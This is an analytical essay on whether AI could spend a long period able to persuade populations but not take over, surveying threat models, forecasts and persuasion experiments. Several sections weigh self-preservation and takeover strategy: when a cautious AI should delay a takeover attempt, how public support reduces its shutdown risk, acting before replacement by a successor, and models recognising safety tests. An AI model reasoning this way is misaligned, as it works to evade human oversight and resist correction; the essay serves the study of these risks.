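# The gap between AI persuasion and AI takeover: whether it exists and how fast it could close

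## The three abilities being compared, and what a gap between them means

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which an AI system, or several acting together, gains control that humans cannot reverse. In *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* (November 2025), KAP, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, suggested that AI might spend a long time short of that point, able to manipulate its users politically but unable to improve itself or seize physical infrastructure. KAP argued that such a system could influence public opinion until people loosened the restrictions on it. This scenario requires a sizeable gap between having enough ability for mass persuasion and having enough for self-improvement or seizing infrastructure. KAP argued strongly that the gap exists but left open how quickly AI would cross it.

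Any answer depends a good deal on where one draws the lines, because persuasion, seizure and self-improvement all come in degrees.

### Weak and strong forms of each ability

Population-scale persuasion is the ability to shift the beliefs or behaviour of large groups, which is different from winning over one person in one conversation. If a chatbot changes someone's mind, that person's friends may change it back within days, and a movement can spread among people who have never used the chatbot. The weak form of this ability would be a small shift of opinion on a single issue. KAP describes a much stronger form, in which an AI builds a following among the 25 to 30 percent of the public who, on KAP's reading of history, take up fanatical new beliefs with little resistance. The AI then wins over institutions that have an interest in serving this following. The percentage is an impression for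 which KAP offers no data.

Infrastructure seizure means taking control of computers, networks, factories or weapons against their owners' will. At the weak end, an AI agent breaks into a company's servers and the administrators remove it the same afternoon. KAP also counts preparatory steps, such as probing networks for weaknesses or starting to build autonomous devices. Takeover requires the strong end, where control survives every attempt to undo it. The evaluation group METR (2026) draws a similar distinction among "rogue deployments", meaning AI agents that run without their developer's permission. In June 2026 it expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

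Recursive self-improvement (RSI) has the least settled meaning of the three. It generally refers to AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term for any process by which AI speeds up the development of future AI, and by that definition RSI has already begun. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that some definitions are loose enough to cover almost any technology in history, while others require AI to fully automate its own improvement. They prefer to ask about self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or chips. Full automation would not guarantee this, because new ideas may get harder to find faster than AI systems get better at finding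 them. So people who say RSI will come after mass persuasion and people who say it is already here may only be using different definitions.

Developers already grade some of these abilities in steps. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, puts the model at the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and at the lower "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. The thresholds are defined separately for each ability and don't share a scale, so the higher grade in cybersecurity doesn't mean the model is better at hacking than at AI self-improvement.

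The endpoint is no better defined. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a post from November 2026, Mowshowitz lists several dates that people forecast as "AI timelines", including when AI has taken over AI research, when human decisions can no longer change the outcome (the point of no return), and when AI is visibly in charge. He expects the loss of control to be gradual. He also quotes an OpenAI employee who complains that some people use "no longer in control" as a euphemism for human extinction, while others use it to mean a slow decline of human influence. A forecaster who ends the gap at the point of no return will predict a shorter gap than one who ends it at visible takeover, even if the two agree on every event in between.

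### The units in which researchers measure progress

Measuring the gap between two abilities requires a scale, and estimating how fast AI moves along that scale requires knowing what drives its progress.

Compute is the amount of calculation a developer's chips can perform. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that total compute grows by a factor of about 3.3 a year, doubling roughly every seven months.

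Training means adjusting the numbers inside a model until it performs better on its data or tasks. The final training run for a released model uses a small part of the research compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final runs used about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and experiments used the rest.

Algorithmic efficiency describes how little training compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of ability. Matching GPT-2, a language model from 2019, took about 700 times less compute in 2026 than in 2019, which is a factor of roughly 2.5 every year.

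A scaling law is a measured relationship between a model's performance and its training compute, training data or size. Depending on the law, the same increase in one of these can improve performance a lot or a little. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer needed ten times the compute to double the length of task a model could manage. With compute growing 3.3-fold a year and nothing else improving, each doubling would take about 23 months.

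The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score for general ability. The research organisation Epoch AI calculates it from many benchmarks and sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 150. A score has no meaning on its own, but a ten-point increase should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is how long a skilled human needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures difficulty, not how long the AI can run unattended. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, but *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) noted that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR has since warned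 that its existing tasks give unreliable readings above 16 hours, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) added that measurement was getting harder still.

Uplift is the factor by which AI assistance multiplies a worker's output, so an engineer who gets twice as much done with AI has an uplift of 2. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from the uplift AI engineers report that each additional ECI point has raised productivity in AI research by around 9% since coding agents appeared. Uplift does not translate directly into faster progress, because researchers must also wait for experiments, which need compute.

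### Order, distance and duration

People who argue about the gap often mix up three questions: which ability arrives first (order), how much more ability takeover requires than population-scale persuasion does (distance, or the capability gap), and how long AI takes to cross that gap (duration).

The order in which AI gains these abilities matters because the capability gap, as KAP describes it, exists only if persuasion comes first. If AI could irreversibly seize infrastructure before it could persuade a population, it would never pass through the stage KAP warns about. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is one of the abilities being compared, but its place in the order also affects the other answers, because an AI system that acquires it early will gain the remaining abilities faster.

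The time needed to close a gap depends on both its size and the pace of progress. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models (models that work through intermediate steps before answering) appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without that feature. The pace may have picked up since. Luisa Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast by October 2026 as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If the whole field doubled its pace, the ECI would rise by 28 points a year. Nobody knows how many points separate persuasion from takeover, so the distances below are invented. Each duration is the distance divided by the pace.

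| Distance to cross | At 6 points a year | At 14 points a year | At 28 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 points | 14 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| 28 points | 4 years 8 months | 2 years | 1 year |

AI that improves by 28 points a year crosses the 28-point gap in 12 months, while AI that improves by 6 points a year takes 14 months to cross a 7-point gap.

A steadily accelerating pace weakens the link further. If the pace starts at *r* points a year and grows exponentially at rate *g*, a distance *D* takes ln(1 + *gD*/*r*)/*g* years. If it starts at 14 points a year and doubles annually (*g* ≈ 0.69), 28 points take about 15 months and 56 points take about 23, so doubling the distance adds only eight months. With acceleration like that, even if takeover is much harder than persuasion, the extra difficulty adds little time.

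A small gap can also close slowly. A speed-bump is anything that slows progress from persuasion to takeover, such as a shortage of compute, a scaling law with low returns, or effective security. A plateau is a stretch in which more compute or research adds little ability. If AI reached a plateau between the two thresholds, even a gap of three or four points could stay open for years. KAP's scenario relies on some obstacle of this kind, so evidence about the size of the gap alone cannot settle whether the scenario is realistic.

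The gap also has no natural unit, so it can look modest on one scale and enormous on another. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that still held, a 28-point gap would mean between five and six doublings, or tasks about fifty times as long.

Persuasion and takeover are also hard to place on one scale because AI abilities are uneven, and an average hides this. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives the model a general ECI of 166, a mathematics score of 170 and a software engineering score of 164. At 14 points a year, the six-point difference between mathematics and software engineering amounts to about five months of progress. Epoch AI also publishes a score for cybersecurity, which bears on infrastructure seizure, but none for persuasion. High scores may also overstate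 what a model can do outside tests. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard for an employee, not even the two with the highest ECI. The index is useful for judging pace, but it cannot show which of the abilities comes first.

### Unable to seize infrastructure, or deterred from it

KAP's definition covers AI systems that don't seize infrastructure because they believe they can't, and systems that believe they could try but judge the likely consequences, such as detection and shutdown, unacceptable. Because the definition depends on what the AI believes, it also covers a system that could seize infrastructure but wrongly believes it can't.

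The intermediate period is the time when AI is capable of population-scale persuasion but either cannot take over or refrains from doing so. This period can outlast the capability gap, because an AI system might become able to take over and still be holding back three years later.

Whether the threat of shutdown deters an AI system from attempting a takeover depends on its chance of success and how much it values its present position. If a successful takeover is worth 1 to the system, shutdown is worth 0, and its present position is worth *s*, then an attempt with probability *p* of success is worth making only if *p* is greater than *s*. A system that values its present position at 0.95 would decline a 90% chance of success. KAP describes a hypothetical system that is roughly this cautious and treats even a small probability of shutdown as too much.

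More skill raises *p*, but so does anything that makes humans less likely to notice or respond, and persuasion could do that without any growth in technical ability. Deterrence can also fail because *s* falls. If the developer announced plans to replace the system, or a rival AI were about to overtake it, waiting would become less attractive, and an attempt with a low chance of success might become worth making. Waiting is most attractive in a unipolar situation, where one AI system or its owner is well ahead of every rival. Inability, by contrast, ends when the system improves or when someone gives it access or resources that it lacked.

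KAP notes that the threat of shutdown also presupposes a system so large that it can run only in a handful of data centres, where people can find it and switch it off. Shutdown would be much less of a threat to a system that could copy itself onto ordinary computers. Containment, the technical and organisational measures that keep an AI system within set limits, affects both sides of the distinction. Isolating a system from outside networks makes seizure harder, and monitoring makes an attempt riskier.

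A deterred system and an incapable one look the same from outside, because neither makes an attempt. Safety tests can help tell them apart, but a model's failure to break out of a test environment is good evidence of inability only to the extent that the model was trying. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, and OpenAI observed more signs of such recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra.

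## Arguments for and against a long interval in which AI can persuade but not take over

Writers on AI risk distinguished persuasion from other routes to power long before KAP's post. They disagreed about whether persuasion would come first and how soon the others would follow.

### Earlier versions of the idea

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, lists them as intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Social manipulation would win the AI human support and help it escape control. Hacking would get it hardware, money and infrastructure, and intelligence amplification would let it improve itself. Bostrom expected AI systems to have uneven skills, so a system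 might have one of these powers and lack the rest. He counted an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeded the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation, a level no human demagogue has come near.

Bostrom's takeover scenario has almost no stage in which AI can only persuade. Researchers build an AI that helps to improve itself, it becomes the main source of its own improvement, and it then perhaps develops whatever superpowers it lacked. It prepares in secret only after that, and finally acts in the open. An AI that was good at AI research could also give itself social skills. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 8*, one participant noted that the reverse is possible, because an AI with great powers of manipulation could get human AI researchers to help it. This counts against a long interval even if persuasion comes first, since an AI could use persuasion to gain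 the other abilities it needs.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose review the guide quotes, doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. If he is right, AI could be much further from takeover than Bostrom supposed. But the same doubt applies to persuasion, so it doesn't show that the abilities to persuade and to take over are far apart.

Daniel Kokotajlo's *Persuasion Tools* (2020) treated persuasion as a technology that could mature before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. His examples included software for testing political messages, recommendation feeds, chatbots, and programs that coach a person in persuading someone else. Weak versions of these tools already existed, and he saw no reason they would need general intelligence to improve. Their makers could also learn from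 millions of conversations, getting feedback much faster than earlier propagandists did.

But Kokotajlo expected progress to be gradual and slow, and defences to improve too. He thought society would become only somewhat worse at working out what is true, and gave a 5% chance that this problem would prove more important than alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. His view therefore implies a long interval in which AI is fairly weak at persuasion. He still thought small effects were worth worrying about, because a society that reasons a little worse is worse at handling other risks from AI and may reach the point of no return sooner.

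Beth Barnes (2021), in *Risks from AI persuasion*, tried to put numbers on the gap. Barnes, who drew heavily on ideas from the researcher Carl Shulman, described three kinds of persuasive AI:

- A highly persuasive AI talks to someone who knows that it may lie and fake evidence. It has an even chance of becoming the source that this person trusts most, at least for the next few days.
- A companion gets to know its user over some months and comes to influence their opinions about as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would.
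- An assistant is so reliable on everyday matters that its user also believes it on matters they can't check, and lets it filter their news.

Barnes then estimated the chance that each would be technically possible, given about $100 million of dedicated effort, at least a year before AI could do long-horizon strategic planning. Barnes gave 15% for the highly persuasive AI and 30% each for the companion and the assistant, but called these numbers "very made-up". The three possibilities overlap to an unknown extent, so the chance of at least one is between 30% and 75%. KAP's definition ends the gap at takeover rather than at strategic planning, so the same estimates would allow a longer gap under that definition.

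The argument for a gap of several years was that training a model to persuade is much easier than training it to act in the world over months or years. Developers can train a model to persuade in conversations that last minutes or hours, then ask people a few days later what they think. At $20 an hour, $100 million would pay for about 30 million ten-minute conversations. Barnes also expected AI companions and assistants to take several years to spread, so they could matter only if the rest of AI progress was fairly slow.

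The best-known version of this idea is a one-sentence post from October 2023, reproduced in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*, in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted superhuman persuasion "well before" superhuman general intelligence. He gave no reasons and did not estimate the time between the two. Superhuman general intelligence is also a different endpoint from takeover, because an AI that was exceptional at hacking but ordinary at most other things might seize infrastructure without reaching it.

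In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), Altman worried that even without superhuman skill at persuasion, a model that the whole world talks to, and that keeps learning from those conversations, might subtly change what everyone believes without anyone intending it. His interviewer, the economist Tyler Cowen, replied that as a professor he finds people pretty hard to persuade. Both could be right, because a shift too small for a professor to notice in any one student could decide a close election if every voter shifted that much in the same direction.

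### KAP's argument

*The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* offers an argument where Altman had offered only a prediction. Its steps are roughly these:

1. The most gifted human beings have won over entire populations.
2. Even the most gifted human beings could not seize all physical infrastructure.
3. So population-scale persuasion takes less ability than infrastructure seizure, and there is a gap between them.
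4. A speed-bump could keep AI inside that gap for a long time.
5. A cautious AI inside the gap would seek human support before it tried anything that might get it shut down.
6. So, if the speed-bump is large enough, an AI could gain control by changing what people are willing to permit.

KAP supports the claim about caution by examining the alternatives. If the AI tried to build some physical means of control, such as a drone factory, the project would at some stage be too big to hide but too small to defend. Winning over a few people at its own company would also be risky, because the company might split, and alarmed outsiders such as legislators or foreign governments could still have the system shut down. Broad public support protects against both dangers. It can also grow gradually, because each group of supporters can help loosen the rules a little, which would let the AI reach more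 people.

KAP argues that mass persuasion is safer for an AI than seizing power, because people are alert to open threats and much less alert to slow changes in their values. The caution that deters an AI from seizing power may therefore not deter it from persuasion. Companies also profit when users are engaged, and democracies are reluctant to regulate speech. According to KAP, an AI would very likely have some low-risk way to shift beliefs at least slightly.

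KAP labels the scenario "very uncertain" and accepts that it relies on one AI being well ahead of the others. A commenter pointed out that it need not involve a scheming AI. A company could use its AI to turn public opinion in its favour, or a model trained on user feedback could drift into doing so. KAP agreed that the original version was too narrow. This widens the scenario considerably, because a company could pursue such a plan whether or not its AI wanted to avoid being shut down.

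### How much human leaders can show

What people can do is a poor measure of how much ability it takes to change the values of nations or to break into all the world's infrastructure, even though some people have done the first and nobody could ever do the second.

Leaders who won over whole nations relied on more than eloquence. Napoleon had an army and a string of victories. Lenin had a party, and he failed for years before he got an opportunity during a war. Both had followers who repeated their message and punished people who ignored it. An AI that was equally persuasive but had no organisation behind it would probably achieve much less. It could use a person as a front, but its plan would then depend on that person's loyalty.

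We also remember the people who won over a country and forget most of those who tried and failed. If 2,000 people in each generation had the talent and ambition to do it and one succeeded, each would have had a 1-in-2,000 chance on average, and it would be odd to call their talent "enough" for population-scale persuasion. The true number of such people could be much higher or lower, since nobody has counted the failures. Few famous politicians have risen to power in more than one political environment, which is another reason to suspect that their success depended heavily on circumstances.

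Skill must have mattered somewhat, since Lenin and Hitler both wrote about their plans years before carrying them out, which is hard to explain by luck alone. An AI also wouldn't have to rely on a single candidate. It could back many and concentrate on those who made progress. If it made 2,000 independent attempts, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^2,000, or about 63%. Real attempts would not be independent, because they would compete for the same followers and exposing one would lead people to look for the others.

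The same history also makes the gap look smaller than KAP suggests. Successful dictators did end up controlling infrastructure. Stalin didn't need to break into a weapons plant because he could order people to build one. KAP finds a wide gap because it compares persuading a population with instantly hacking all physical infrastructure, which is about the hardest way to seize control. If an AI could also seize control by giving orders to the people who run the machines, one with a large enough following may already be close to takeover.

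The dictators' power was not permanent, because they relied on subordinates who could disobey, had foreign enemies, and eventually died. An AI with a comparable following would also have foreign enemies and subordinates who could disobey, although it could watch those subordinates more closely than any secret police and would not grow old. The human record therefore gives some support for a gap between swaying a nation and controlling it *irreversibly*, but much less for a gap between swaying it and controlling its factories.

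### Whether persuasion would come first

Even a complete historical record would show only which feat is harder for people, and the order could be different for AI. People have long depended on winning allies and partners, so evolution favoured those who were good at persuading others and resisting manipulation. It did far less to make people good at mathematics or at finding flaws in software. This is a reason to expect AI to overtake people in mathematics and programming long before it does so in persuasion. Hacking is more like programming than politics, so if this argument is right, AI might be able to seize infrastructure before it can persuade the population of a country.

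Training methods give a further reason to expect this. A computer can check a proof or run a program almost instantly, but there is no equally good test for persuasion. Barnes acknowledged that what people say just after a conversation may not be what they believe, or what they will act on later. Barnes found persuasion easier to train than long-range planning, but it looks harder to train than hacking. Both comparisons could be right, in which case AI would for some time be excellent at hacking, fair at persuasion and poor at long-range planning. OpenAI's decision to put GPT-6.2 Astra at its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity is consistent with that order.

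A takeover probably requires strategy as well as hacking, so an AI that excels at hacking might still be far from capable of one. There could therefore be an intermediate period, but it would differ from KAP's because the AI could already break into a great deal of infrastructure and would lack only the ability to keep control of it.

Another objection is that persuasion has a low ceiling. A child can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, and no amount of intelligence improves on that, whereas the best chess players keep getting better. Persuasion may be closer to noughts and crosses. Past a fairly modest level of skill, salespeople succeed mainly by finding the right customers and making many attempts. People also resist when they think someone is manipulating them, and political outcomes depend on so many other things that a better message may add little. The evidence Barnes reviewed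 in 2021 fits this view. Political canvassing in the United States had small effects if any, only about 5% of Americans switched their party leaning between 2011 and 2017, and studies of propaganda found effects of perhaps one or two percentage points of the vote.

A low ceiling on persuasion could either prevent the interval or lengthen it. If the ceiling is so low that no persuader can sway a population, the interval will never start. If it is just high enough to make this possible, AI will gain the ability early, perhaps long before it can take over.

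Barnes replied that the low numbers came from very brief contact, in some cases a few minutes of television a week. Friends and partners seem to influence people much more, but their time is limited. An AI could talk to millions of people for hours each, which no politician can do, and it could adapt to each person, while a speech has to suit everyone who hears it. Ordinary human skill at that scale might be enough to move a population, even if nothing can ever be much more persuasive than the best human.

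In *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, Cody Rushing (2026) goes further and argues that rhetorical skill may hardly matter. Rushing considers AI systems that outperform people at every job that can be done remotely and that speed up AI research a hundredfold. People would trust these systems because they had been right so often. If an AI adviser had saved a politician from several serious mistakes, the politician would find it hard to dismiss its next warning, especially if the same AI also wrote the staff briefings and summarized constituents' letters. Checking everything independently would be slow, and officials who did it would fall behind those who didn't. Rushing thinks such an AI could get most people to accept something slightly crazy, such as a false claim that a longtime adviser was working against them, but couldn't make them believe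 that 1 + 1 = 3.

If Rushing is right, AI that can automate research will also be highly persuasive, so AI will become highly persuasive no later than it can automate research, and possibly earlier. This is a good argument against the view that AI will transform the world while remaining bad at influencing people, but it does little to support KAP. If the strongest kind of persuasion comes from being extremely useful, it may arrive at the same time as self-improvement, with no interval between them.

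Rushing's critics point out that politicians already depend on technical advisers, many of whom exaggerate the threats in their own field, and that democracies have survived this. Rushing replies that a human adviser influences few decision-makers and leaves most of the thinking to them, while an AI could assist, advise and filter information for much of a government at once. Which side is right probably depends on how capable the AI is. As long as officials can follow its reasoning, or ask a competing AI to look for errors, it is much like any other adviser. Rushing says it is uncertain whether competing AIs would expose each other's lies, since they might collude or never see each other's work.

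### Whether a cautious AI would wait

Even if an AI does reach the gap KAP describes, persuading people first would still have to serve it better than attempting a takeover immediately.

Suppose an immediate takeover attempt would succeed 60% of the time. A campaign of persuasion would first raise the chance to 90%, but with probability *q* something interrupts the campaign before the AI can act, and the takeover fails. Waiting then succeeds with probability 0.9(1 − *q*), which is higher than 0.6 only if *q* is less than one third.

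The figures are invented, but in general the highest risk of interruption worth accepting is one minus the ratio of the chance of success now to the chance of success after persuasion. The table keeps the chance of success after persuasion at 90% and varies the chance of success now.

| Chance of success if it acts now | Highest risk of interruption worth accepting |
|---|---|
| 10% | 89% |
| 30% | 67% |
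| 60% | 33% |
| 85% | 6% |

KAP's strategy makes most sense early in the capability gap, when an AI has little hope of taking over and can reasonably run large risks while it builds support. The strategy becomes less appealing as AI gets closer to being able to take over without help, because an AI that would very probably succeed already has almost no reason to wait.

Keeping the total risk to one third is also quite demanding in a long campaign. If the monthly risk is constant, it can be no higher than about 3.3% over one year, or about 1.7% over two.

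Detection is one thing that could interrupt an AI's persuasion campaign. If an AI had a 1% chance of being detected every hour, the cumulative chance would pass one third after about 40 hours and reach 99.9% within 30 days. An attempt to change a nation's values could not stay secret for long at that rate. But detection stops the campaign only if people respond by shutting the AI down, so the relevant risk is the chance of detection multiplied by the chance that detection leads to shutdown. Persuasion reduces the chance of shutdown. Even for an AI that was certain to be detected, waiting could still be worthwhile if fewer than a third of such detections led to shutdown. The difficulty for the AI is getting started, because it has no supporters at first and people could switch it off with little political opposition.

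Rival AI systems are another source of interruption, and public support offers less protection against them. Several AI companies are within months of one another in capability. While an AI spent years shifting public opinion, a competitor's system with different goals could catch up. If the chance of this were 5% a month, the cumulative chance would pass one third during the eighth month, even if no human noticed the campaign. Persuasion might still be useful as part of a faster plan, for example by getting the AI's own developer to cooperate or governments to hold rivals back.

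KAP answers that an expensive scaling law might keep one actor ahead for a long time. Other obstacles to AI progress would not have that effect. One example, discussed in the comments on *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, is strict legal limits on training computation, an idea associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. These limits could hold AI at an intermediate level for years, but many organisations can afford a training run of 10^24 operations, so no single system would be far ahead. The limits would also give persuasive AI systems an obvious restriction to campaign against.

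An AI might even regard its own successor as a rival. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, by the law professor Peter Salib (2023), challenges the common assumption that any capable AI would improve itself because greater ability helps with almost every goal. The improved system might have different goals and would then want to keep them, so an AI that doesn't know how to align its successors might prefer to stay as it is. On a Lawfare podcast, Salib said that recursive self-improvement is somewhat less dangerous than the standard account suggests if AI learns to recognise this risk first.

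This reluctance could prolong the interval, since an AI might be able to improve itself and choose not to. But developers train new models whether or not the existing ones approve. An AI that expects to be replaced by one with different goals has limited time to act, and it can't rely on building a smarter system that it doesn't trust. It may instead try to take over early with the abilities it has. Salib's argument supports a long interval mainly where the AI has some say over whether anyone builds its successor.

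### Whether persuasion alone would be enough

These arguments all assume that an AI able to persuade people would still need some other ability to take over. Some people think persuasion alone would be enough, given time.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the main systems of society through incremental progress in AI, without a sudden advance or an AI plotting to seize power. Machines would become more competitive than humans as workers, decision-makers, artists and even companions. Institutions that no longer needed people would gradually stop serving their interests, and eventually people would be unable to reverse the process. A persuasive AI could contribute by making each new transfer of responsibility seem sensible. On this view there is no capability gap, because population-scale persuasion is already sufficient for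 takeover, and the only delay is the time the process takes.

An AI might also settle for less than full control. *Partial value takeover without world takeover* suggests that an AI with unusual values could do better by promoting them openly than by risking everything on a small chance of taking over the world. Suppose full control is worth 1 to the AI and an attempt has a 2% chance of succeeding, while open advocacy has an 80% chance of gaining influence worth 0.05. Advocacy is then worth 0.04 on average, twice as much as the attempt. An AI that reasoned this way could continue persuading people indefinitely without attempting a takeover. Its influence would not amount to takeover as long as people could still change their minds.

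On the slow route, an AI that can persuade people but can't operate mines, factories and power stations still needs human workers. It could encourage people to build robots that would end this dependence, but construction takes years, and competing AI systems would appear in the meantime. Competition is a serious problem for a single AI with a plan, but much less of one for the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which people could lose their influence to many rival systems just as they could to one.

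Gradual loss of control is also hard to reconcile with the speed-bump in AI progress that KAP relies on. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted progress. If that progress continues, AI may become able to seize infrastructure or improve itself while the gradual process is still at an early stage. But if progress stops too soon, machines may never be good enough to replace people in the jobs that give people influence. Persuasion alone would have time to bring about loss of control only if AI stalled at a fairly specific level, where it could replace most people but not take over by force.

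## Experiments on how well AI persuades people in conversation

Researchers can test part of this dispute by having AI argue with people and measuring how far their opinions move. In a typical trial, a participant rates their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chats with an AI that argues for it, and rates it again. The persuasive effect is the average shift, in points on that scale, compared with that of a control group. Persuading individuals is only part of persuading a population, but the trials show whether AI is now more persuasive than humans and whether larger models keep getting more persuasive.

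### AI against expert human persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with some of the most skilled human persuaders they could recruit. Their four experiments involved 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. They preregistered all four, meaning they recorded their plans before collecting any data.

The first three experiments covered opinions on ten British policy questions. Software randomly matched each participant with a human or an AI for a text conversation and did not tell them which they had. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The control group chatted with GPT-4o about a neutral topic, so comparing against it removes any shift that comes just from chatting with an AI and answering the same questions twice. The persuading AI systems, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were instructed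 to use facts and evidence in their arguments.

The weakest human opponents were ordinary crowd workers paid £12 an hour. To find better ones, the researchers held a four-round tournament among 1,154 crowd workers and invited roughly the top tenth. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000 and a bonus for each conversation. For the third experiment, the researchers recruited professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations on the job.

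| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 laypeople selected by tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

No individual human in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI average. Among participants who initially opposed a statement, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans.

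The elite debaters, who averaged nine years of competitive experience, were only 3.6 points more persuasive than random laypeople. This fits the view that extra skill adds only modestly to persuasiveness. But AI's lead over the debaters was larger than the debaters' lead over laypeople, so human experts had not reached the limit of how persuasive it is possible to be.

Some of the experiment's rules held the human persuaders back. They couldn't paste in prepared text, which kept out AI-written answers, and they couldn't start typing until their partner had replied. Experienced politicians or salespeople might also have done better than debaters, who normally speak to judges.

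### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They practised against the AI, read its instructions and saw how well each of their own earlier conversations had worked. They could also pick any point in those conversations and see what the AI would have written there. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.5. AI's lead shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1. (The 6.0 comes from a joint analysis of the first two experiments, so it differs from the 4.6 in the table.)

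The same experiment included an AI that had to write at human length and speed. In the first experiment, debaters averaged 54 words a message and took about 95 seconds over each, while the AI averaged 294 words and replied in under a second. The researchers now made the AI wait about 92 seconds before each reply and asked it for much shorter messages. Because models follow word limits only loosely, the researchers adjusted the requested length every day to keep the AI's average close to the target.

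Under these limits, AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The slowed AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the ordinary AI, although its conversations had about as many turns.

The experiment changed length and speed together, so it can't show which mattered more. The slowed AI still had about twice the effect of random laypeople and matched champion debaters who had just spent eight hours studying how to beat it.

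### Volume of information or a grasp of minds

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute AI's lead mainly to how much information it can deliver. The ordinary AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed AI made about 12. Slowing the AI lowered participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they learned by about 12 points each, but lowered their sense that it understood them by only about 7. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims statistically explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

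*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that models became only slightly more persuasive when they had information about the listener. This matters because a persuader with a deeper grasp of minds should benefit from knowing more about its listener. The three experiments involved 76,977 British participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. Some models received the participant's initial opinion and reasons for holding it, and the researchers trained others on data that also included age, gender and politics. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, which the published version compares with an effect of 8.5 points without it.

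The researchers also assigned the models different strategies at random. Models told to argue with facts and evidence had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to use a canvassing technique based on sympathetic listening, did worse than those given the simple instruction.

The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, however. The coached debaters' 54% increase amounted to about 1.6 extra claims, which implies they made only four or five per conversation. The slowed AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive, so each of the debaters' claims was apparently more persuasive on average.

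Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found further exceptions. They tested seven models on 19,145 people and measured how many came to support the model's position. A prompt to use facts made Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 more persuasive, but it cut GPT-5's effect from 20 percentage points to 11. Conversations with more numbers and named sources were no more persuasive than others. Persuasion was most strongly associated with messages that urged people to do something, such as calling their representative. This association is hard to interpret because a model may make such requests mostly to people who already seem convinced.

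*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether AI can work out what someone believes and wants. In its game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals by deciding which facts to reveal. Revealing everything leads the target to the wrong choice, so the persuader has to know what the target already believes and wants. When the target was a perfectly rational bot, OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, did very well if it could see this information, but no better than chance if it had to find out by asking. Human persuaders did moderately well in both conditions. When the targets were people, o3 outperformed the human persuaders, but its advantage was clear only when it could see what the target knew and wanted.

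So a model could be very persuasive while being poor at finding out what someone thinks. Newer models may well be better at this. If AI's present lead comes mostly from how much it writes, the lead arrived early because writing quickly was among the first things language models could do. Understanding individual listeners better could still increase that lead, in which case today's results would be a poor guide to how persuasive AI could become.

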